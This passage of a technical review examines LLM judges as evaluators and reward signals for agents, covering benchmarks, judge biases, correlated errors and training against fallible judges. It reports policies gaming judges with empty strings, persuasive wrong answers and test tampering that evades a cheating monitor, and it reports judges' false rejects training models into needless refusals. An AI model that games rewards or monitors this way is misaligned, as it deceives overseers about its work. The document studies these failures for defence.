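Many agent tasks produce no patch, so the judge has to work from a record of what happened. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts by agents to complete tasks in 59 Android apps. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The resulting benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, compares six judging methods, each with five language models.

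The 30 judges misjudged 9% to 24% of the attempts. Some of these errors may come from unclear cases, since pairs of human annotators agreed on only 88.4% before discussing their differences. The simplest method, which shows the model up to 48 screenshots and asks for a verdict, matched or beat most of the purpose-built ones.

The kind of mistake varied greatly with the model used, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Among attempts that at least four of the five purpose-built methods misjudged, 30 of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini were false rejects, while 71 of the 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B were false accepts. In one task, an agent asked to create a note typed the text but never saved the file. The judges accepted the attempt because the text was on the screen, but a program that looked for the file would have rejected it.

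Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on one of four reward sources and measured its success with a program that inspects the phone's state:

| Source of the reward | Judge accuracy | Share of acceptances that are right | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that inspects the phone | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| Judge using GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| Judge using GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
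| Judge using Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, although the program had an advantage because it also did the final scoring. The two least accurate judges made the same number of mistakes, but one of them, GPT-5.2, made fewer false accepts, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. This fits the idea that false accepts do more harm in training than false rejects, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

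### Faults missing from what the judge reads

Some errors are unavoidable because the judge never sees the evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, September 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly. A program copies a correct run and inserts one fault, such as issuing the refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged.

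A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical in both versions. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

A short calculation shows why the first judge could not succeed. Suppose a faulty attempt and a correct one look identical in the material the judge reads, and the judge rejects that material with probability p. It is then right about the faulty attempt with probability p and about the correct one with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy on the pair is

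(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

regardless of p. A stronger model, a stricter instruction or a vote among several judges can only change p, so the judge catches more faults only by rejecting just as many correct attempts. To do better, it needs more of the record, or tools to look for the evidence itself.

A judge that reads only a patch cannot tell whether the agent worked it out or copied it from the internet, so the Qwen team's monitor also reads commands and network requests. In EvilGenie, GPT-5, as the judge, missed two hacks on a problem with an incorrect test case. It did not see the test cases, so code written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake.

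A judge that reads the evidence may not use it. Mohammadi showed the model every step the agent took but asked it to assess only the reply. The model still flagged many of the hidden faults, but it missed most cases where the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. Even when told to check each step, the model rarely flagged invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

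In November 2026, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the method to agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri inserted 416 faults into correct runs, including tenfold dose errors, orders for the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. Six models then judged the faulty and correct versions separately. The table shows how many percentage points more often they flagged the faulty version:

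| What the judges read | Fault leaves the answer unchanged | Fault changes the answer | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | +46 | +16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | +81 | +68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | +81 | +59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the answer could not detect even the faults that changed it. A wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one until the judge compares it with the patient's record. Seeing the record system's responses helped the judges most and also removed most of the false alarms.

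Reading the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. The agent's account may have persuaded them, but some judges also treated contradictions as harmless. In a sample of 40 verdicts where a judge wrongly called a run safe, the judge acknowledged in nine that the reported value contradicted the record.

Planted faults are useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong, but real agents may make different mistakes. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, the only faults the rule-based checker found were cases where the agent stopped too early. Stopping early changes the reply, so a judge that reads only the reply has some chance of noticing it.

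### Biases that change a pass/fail verdict

Most research on judge bias measures which of two answers a judge prefers. For a pass/fail reward, the important biases are those that make a judge accept work it would otherwise reject.

Judges may be more lenient towards their own mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether a program would pass particular unit tests, then compared the answers with the real results. Among programs that failed a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to have predicted a pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio for GPT-5 was 20, but that multiplies a small error rate, since GPT-5 was right on about 97% of all the tests. Some models showed no such bias, and MobileJudgeBench found no general leniency towards agents from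 the judge's own family.

The bias can arise without favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it in the same way when it judges the result. This matters for systems such as Behavioral Self-Rewarding, where the policy judges its own attempts. Favouritism would affect every attempt in a group equally, but a shared misreading could make a wrong attempt look best.

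Superficial features of code can also change a verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), longer variable names made judges more likely to call a program correct, whether or not it was. The effect began with two-character names and grew with length. Judges differ in how they respond to the length of an answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama favoured padded answers over short ones, Claude slightly favoured the short ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so developers need to test the particular judge they plan to use.

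The order of presentation mainly affects judges that compare attempts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of general-purpose models fell by 8 to 24 points when the measure took order into account. A judge that reads one patch at a time avoids this problem but may still be sensitive to the layout of its instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order of the criteria or score options in a rubric can shift the verdict on a single answer. Judging the same work several times with the order changed reduces the effect but takes more computation.

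### What approval by both signals is worth

The share of a judge's approved repairs that are genuine depends on both its error rates and the share of genuine fixes among the patches it sees. Suppose 100 patches pass the tests, of which 60 are genuine fixes and 40 are shortcuts. If the judge accepts 90% of the genuine fixes and 20% of the shortcuts, it accepts 54 genuine fixes and 8 shortcuts, so 87% of the patches it accepts are genuine.

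If training later changes the policy so that only 20 of every 100 passing patches are genuine, the same judge approves 18 genuine fixes and 16 shortcuts, so only 53% of the patches it approves are genuine, although its error rates have not changed.

| Genuine fixes among 100 passing patches | Genuine fixes accepted | Shortcuts accepted | Genuine share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 87% |
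| 20 | 18 | 16 | 53% |

The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of genuine fixes for each shortcut:

odds after judging = odds before judging × (share of genuine fixes accepted / share of shortcuts accepted)

When this judge accepts a fix, the odds that the fix is genuine are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. They rise from 1.5 to 6.75 (about 87%) in the first case, and from 0.25 to 1.125 (about 53%) in the second. To reach 87% in the second case, the judge would have to accept only about 3% of shortcuts while still accepting 90% of genuine fixes. Training can also raise the share of shortcuts accepted, if the policy learns what the judge overlooks.

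The same arithmetic applies to warnings about rare faults. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of clinical runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

Developers can make the acceptance rule stricter, but it will then reject more correct work. With GPT-5-mini on MobileJudgeBench, accepting an attempt when three of the six methods approved it gave a precision of 90.0% and kept 93.3% of the successful attempts. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but kept only 67.4%.

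### When the check and the judge make the same mistakes

The calculation above uses the judge's false-accept rate on shortcuts that have already passed the tests. Developers who measure the rate on wrong patches in general may get a much lower figure. Suppose that 20 of 100 wrong patches pass the tests, and that the judge would accept 20 of the 100. If the judge's mistakes were independent of the tests' mistakes, about four patches would get past both (20% of 20). If the judge missed exactly the same faults as the tests, all 20 would.

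Even a partial overlap between the judge's errors and the tests' errors lowers the share of approved patches that are genuine. If the judge accepts half of the shortcuts that pass the tests, instead of the 20% it accepts among wrong patches in general, that share falls from 87% to 73% (54 of 74) in the first case above and from 53% to 31% (18 of 58) in the second.

Tests and judges are likely to miss some of the same faults because a subtle fault can escape both the test writer and the judge, especially if the judge's reference repair comes from the developers who wrote the tests.

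Adding judges does little to correct mistakes that they all make. In MobileJudgeBench, 48 of the 931 attempts misled at least four of the five purpose-built methods when they ran on GPT-5-mini. If the methods' errors were independent, their error rates would predict roughly three such attempts. Some of the overlap may come from weaknesses in their shared language model, and some from attempts that are hard for any judge.

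Using different models as judges reduces the mistakes they share but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Ghafouri combined six judges from three model families, but this increased the gap between how often faulty and correct runs were flagged only from 81 points, for the best single judge, to about 85. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples, the vote missed 42 invented promises, and all three samples had missed 32 of them.

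Evaluation methods that work in different ways can catch more of each other's misses. Ghafouri took the clinical tasks from MedAgentBench, whose own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. A majority vote of the judges flagged 95% of these runs. A separate rule-based checker caught every skipped check but missed every wrong medical code, while the majority vote caught all the wrong codes. The checker alone detected 71% of the faults and the majority vote 87%. Counting a run as faulty if either method flagged it raised detection to 97%.

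This combination could still raise more false alarms in practice. Ghafouri chose the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not flag any of them by mistake.

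## What a model learns when it is trained against a fallible judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rate on a fixed collection of attempts, but during training the policy keeps producing new ones. The algorithm reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so a flaw the judge overlooks can come to dominate the policy's output, even if it hardly matters in a test set. False rejects can instead teach the policy to stop doing something it does well. Most experiments on these effects use mathematics or trivia questions, where researchers know the right answers, and very few involve repairs.

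### Rewards for empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and classified the policy's response as correct or incorrect. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

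The researchers then gave ten strings of this kind, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table compares the false accepts with each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers:

| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Highest rate for one string on one set | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
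| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B (the repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments closely matched people's, but it still accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. A test set of ordinary answers is unlikely to reveal this weakness because ordinary answers are rarely one word long.

Zhao and colleagues do not settle why judges accept such strings. Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. A judge that sees both the question and the correct answer may therefore be completing the solution itself and then approving the result. On more general questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see the question to grade those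 answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the large Qwen model's average false-accept rate to 50.9% but raised the small one's to 40.4%.

To fix this, they trained the judge on examples of the problem. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments did not include any of the ten test strings, so the low rates in the table's last row show that the judge learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

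Some newer models resist these strings without special training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on two Qwen models from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only a lone "{". Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings.

### Wrong answers that look right

A judge that rejects every empty answer can still accept a fluent wrong one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to produce answers like those it had accepted. Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to assess. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems had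 risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were well organised and contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's rewards caused the gap to widen.

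A model trained against a jury of several judges can still learn to write wrong answers that they all accept. Zhou used judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and rewarded an answer only if all three accepted it. During training, the share of wrong answers that passed this unanimous vote rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

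The policy had therefore not just learned the separate quirks of three judges. If each judge accepts answers more readily when they look plausible, a more plausible wrong answer gains votes from all of them. Requiring unanimity raises the standard of plausibility that an answer has to meet, but it does not add a test of correctness. (The outside judge came from the same family as one jury member, so some of its increase may reflect shared training.)

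Zhou also shows how far acceptance can exceed accuracy. Since a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers,

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

With an accuracy of 20%, the gap can reach 80 percentage points. When Zhou let the model reason first, it solved 84% of problems on a related test, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was actually about 9. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, but exploitation is not inevitable even there. A Gemma policy learned to exploit the judge in three of five runs.

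Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern using GRPO and separate judges whose parameters stayed fixed. Under four of these judges, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters changed as follows over 150 training steps:

| Judge | Correct answers: before / after | Answers the judge accepts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 33% / 2% | 62% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% / 9% | 68% / 100% |
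| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% / 25% | 57% / 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% / 33% | 47% / 58% |

The weaker judges made the small policy worse, and the strongest judge in the table did not improve it. The policy did not clearly improve when Wang rewarded correct answers either, so the judges may not be the only cause. But a policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, and it did not clearly improve with any judge.

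In one problem about three children's drawings, the policy correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

Within each model family, the larger judge resisted exploitation better, but size did not reliably predict resistance across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training reduced the rate of rejecting wrong answers by 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Judges that separated right answers from wrong ones better before training (a higher AUC) tended to be fooled less severely. Wang could not show whether this ability or the difference in skill between judge and policy determines how quickly exploitation begins.

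Similar exploitation can occur without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to satisfy a judge of the agent's explanations. Eventually, every explanation began with a fixed paragraph of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the paragraph contained nothing useful.

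### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check more carefully did little to stop it from accepting wrong answers. When Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem independently and reject answers it was unsure about, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. The rate fell to 1.2% when the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

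Zhou's explanation is that a visible answer influences the judge's supposedly independent solution. If the judge really works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy. Therefore

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where accuracy refers to the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems, so the limit is about 7%. A false-accept rate of 71.9% shows that the first judge was not comparing the policy's answer with an independent solution.

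Zhou also trained the policy with a stricter version of the judge, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

Having the judge answer first works only if it can solve the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs per problem and compared their verdicts with unit tests. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, answering first reduced the gap between its acceptance rate and the pass rate from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

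Exact matching does not work for repairs, because two correct patches can look completely different. Before reading a patch, a judge could instead write down which line or setting is at fault and what behaviour must survive, then check the patch against those notes. This is an untested extension of Zhou's result. A reference repair also gives the judge an answer that does not depend on the policy, as in Li and colleagues' training on failed builds. But the judge that accepted "Solution" was also given the correct answer, so supplying a reference does not ensure that the judge uses it.

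### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may accept a certain kind of bad answer every time, but the policy cannot learn to produce it for reward if it never tries it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose the policy makes 256 attempts per step. In 2% of them, its entire answer is "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time. In another 0.5%, its entire answer is "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time. The exposures are about 3.5 and 1.1 rewarded attempts per step, so the policy should exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepts the other string at a higher rate.

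To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The 14 kinds of bad answer they studied appeared in only 19 of 174,760 attempts at first, so they taught the model to produce each kind at a low, known rate before reinforcement learning began. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-accept rate alone identified that flaw in six of these runs, and how often the model produced each flaw identified it alone in two.

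They also recorded some predictions before training. In six runs with only two planted flaws each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the preparatory examples, exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw every time. In four other runs, they blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted which remaining flaw would be exploited first in three of them. In two of these four runs, the blocked flaw was the one the policy had exploited first in the corresponding main run. Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the policy found another flaw.

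In the run where the prediction failed, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted flaw, barely more than the 26% it accepted across all the policy's answers. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so an attempt gains little on average if the judge accepts it about as often as the others. Exposure does not account for this comparison.

All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. An accepted bad answer to a hard problem is often one of the few rewarded attempts in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect in programming tasks where the policy could tamper with the tests. Without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in every run on hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones.

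Developers could estimate exposure before starting an expensive training run, but only for flaws they already know how to recognise. Lyu and colleagues studied mostly short, fixed phrases, using one small policy. Mistakes like the wrong sum in the drawing problem are harder to count because they can take endless forms. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw to be exploited. In several runs, that flaw was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often.

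### False rejects that become refusals

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to either answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, including questions they got wrong. Yue and Vance therefore tested stricter judges, including ones that accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

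Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had not removed this knowledge.

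The model learned to say "I don't know" about former states because that answer earned 0.5, while correct answers earned an average of 1/12, or about 0.08. The model can tell when a question concerns a former state, so it can give the same answer for states that were not in the training data.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with its recorded verdicts and changed only those on the 12 correct answers. In one version, the verdicts accepted as many answers overall as an answer key would, and Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all were "reject". With a stricter set of verdicts, rejecting only four of the 12 led Llama to refuse 85%.

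A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, did not help here either. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Judges from different companies tended to doubt the same correct answers, just as Zhou's three judges tended to accept the same wrong ones.

Overall statistics would not have revealed the problem. Models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often refused about as many questions they could have answered, but spread these refusals more evenly. Yue and Vance recommend testing a judge on answers that are very likely correct before using it in training, and counting its rejections separately for each kind of question. After training, developers should break down the model's refusals in the same way.

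False accepts had a different effect in these experiments. The model memorised the rewarded wrong answer for that question, with almost no effect on new questions. This seems to conflict with Zhou's results, where new wrong answers also became more convincing. The difference may be that Zhou's policy learned a way of writing answers. Yue and Vance found that such habits do carry over, since rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

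Repair agents usually cannot earn half the reward by choosing something like "I don't know". A judge's low confidence in one kind of repair, such as deleting code, would therefore probably push the policy towards other kinds. The policy might learn, for example, to add a workaround and leave unwanted code in place. No study has tested this. Yue and Vance looked for similar effects in a different task, deciding which requests to refuse, but the judges' errors there were not concentrated in particular kinds of request, so the study could not show whether such effects occur.

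A false reject would do the most harm under a gate like Sun and colleagues', where a correct repair gets no reward without the judge's approval. Developers who use a gate therefore have the most reason to test the judge before training on deletions, rollbacks and other kinds of repair that are known to be correct.

### Which judges produce better models

A more accurate judge does not always produce a better model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with long answers to medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained two small policies with two judges, varied how the judges reported their verdicts, and had a stronger model grade the results. They also compared the judges' verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models.

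| Change to the judge | Effect on the trained models | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Mixed, and lower in all four settings with the larger judge |
| Give the verdict before explaining it | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 comparisons | Highest in five of eight settings |
| Assess one criterion at a time instead of all at once | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Higher in seven of eight settings |

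Ratings from the larger judge were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, but they produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings distinguish answers that would otherwise tie. The improvements were small, with 13 of the 16 differences between ratings and true-or-false verdicts below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final grader also used rubrics, so both it and the training judge could miss problems that the rubrics did not mention.

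Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when they trained a model with a strong judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete according to the rubrics, but less accurate and less concise.

A judge's size is also an unreliable guide to how well it trains a policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters trained policies about as well as one with 235 billion. The paper's explanation is that a judge's general ability matters less than how consistently it applies a rubric and how well it distinguishes between answers.

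Wong and colleagues point out that accuracy also does not measure whether a policy can learn the pattern in a judge's mistakes. They compared real judges with simulated ones that gave the correct verdict 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. The simulated judges prevented cheating at least as well as real judges of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can learn which comments or explanations persuade a real judge, but it cannot learn which cheating attempts will get past one that errs at random.

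Random errors still affect what cheating pays. In their programming task, passing the tests earned 3 points, compiling earned 0.5, and the judge's penalty for suspected cheating was 3. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, an attempt to cheat earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Honest attempts earned about 1.25, because about 35% of them solved the problem and the judge wrongly penalised one in ten. If the policy had solved fewer problems, or the judge had missed more cheating, honest attempts could have earned less than cheating.

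These results suggest testing a judge in a short training run, with an independent measure of success, before relying on it.

### Putting a check in front of the judge

An empty answer such as "Solution" does not compile and cannot pass tests that expose the original bug. If the reward requires both passing the check and the judge's approval, a wrong repair can earn it only if both wrongly accept it. The reward rule alone does not establish how often such repairs occur or how easily a policy finds them.

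Combining automated checks with a judge gives weaker protection when one signal alone earns credit, as the judge's approval does in CCrepairBench and a successful build does in Li and colleagues' system. An outage can also end on its own, so an agent that did nothing might pass a health probe.

Lyu and colleagues' measure could be extended to repairs by including the check:

exposure = attempts per step × share with the flaw × share of those that pass the check × share of those passes that the judge accepts

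Suppose 10% of attempts delete the faulty function, 90% of these deletions pass the automated check, and the judge accepts 5% of those that pass. Another 4% of attempts add a length limit that blocks only some dangerous inputs, 60% of these patches pass the check, and the judge accepts half of those. With 256 attempts per step, about 1.2 deletions and 3.1 inadequate limits would earn the full reward, compared with about 23 and 6 under the check alone. Adding the judge would reduce both, but the policy would be more likely to learn the inadequate limit first. These numbers are invented, and nobody has tested whether how often a shortcut is rewarded predicts which one a repair agent learns.

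The check may also make each remaining mistake have a larger effect on training. Fewer shortcuts earn a reward, but GRPO reinforces a shortcut especially strongly when it is the only rewarded attempt in its group.

Wong and colleagues' programming experiment comes close to testing how exploitation changes when a judge penalises it. The policy could replace the function that ran the tests, which made any program pass, and a judge penalised attempts that it recognised as cheating. In most runs, the policy still learned to cheat, and the remaining cheating attempts were harder for the judge to recognise. Of the cheating attempts, 29% included an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test results, compared with 5% for each in runs without a judge.

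Other judges missed many of these attempts too. In the three runs examined, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Exploitation therefore moved to attempts that both the tests and the judge approved, as the argument predicts. But a single trick disabled the tests completely, so the experiment provides little evidence about a compiler or test suite that the policy cannot tamper with. The Qwen team update their monitor during training to catch new tricks, which a fixed judge cannot do.

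Compilers ignore comments, so a patch can pass automated checks while containing comments that might persuade a judge. Developers could strip comments and printed messages from a patch before the judge reads it, and withhold the agent's explanation. This might hide useful information, but it would give the agent fewer ways to influence the verdict without changing what the program does.

Wrong repairs that pass a good check are likely to resemble real ones. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* describes three common kinds among agents' patches for the Linux kernel. Some return early, before the point where the program crashed. Others give a variable a valid value when they should report an error. A third kind leaves related data or error handling inconsistent. All three stop the crash, so only the judge or further tests can reject them.

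Judges may find such half-finished repairs especially hard to reject. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly marked a criterion as met. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer provided only one. A repair judge applies a similar criterion if it has to decide whether a patch both removes the fault and preserves the intended behaviour. Asking the two questions separately might help, since Zhang and colleagues found that judges were usually more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time.

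The high exploitation rates from question answering do not apply directly to repair. Zhou and Wang identified wrong answers by comparing them with known correct ones, which is itself an automated check. If they had run that check before the judge, almost none of the wrong answers they counted would have earned a reward. In repair, the remaining danger is faults that the available check misses, and these experiments did not measure how well judges catch those.

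The human review in Li and colleagues' study provides more direct evidence. People agreed with most of the judge's acceptances after training, so the policy had not learned to fool both signals most of the time, but the review cannot show whether training made the judge's mistakes more common. Researchers could find out by training a repair agent with a check and a judge, then regularly testing its accepted repairs with attacks or tests not used in the reward. For security flaws, they could use PatchBench's stored crashing inputs.
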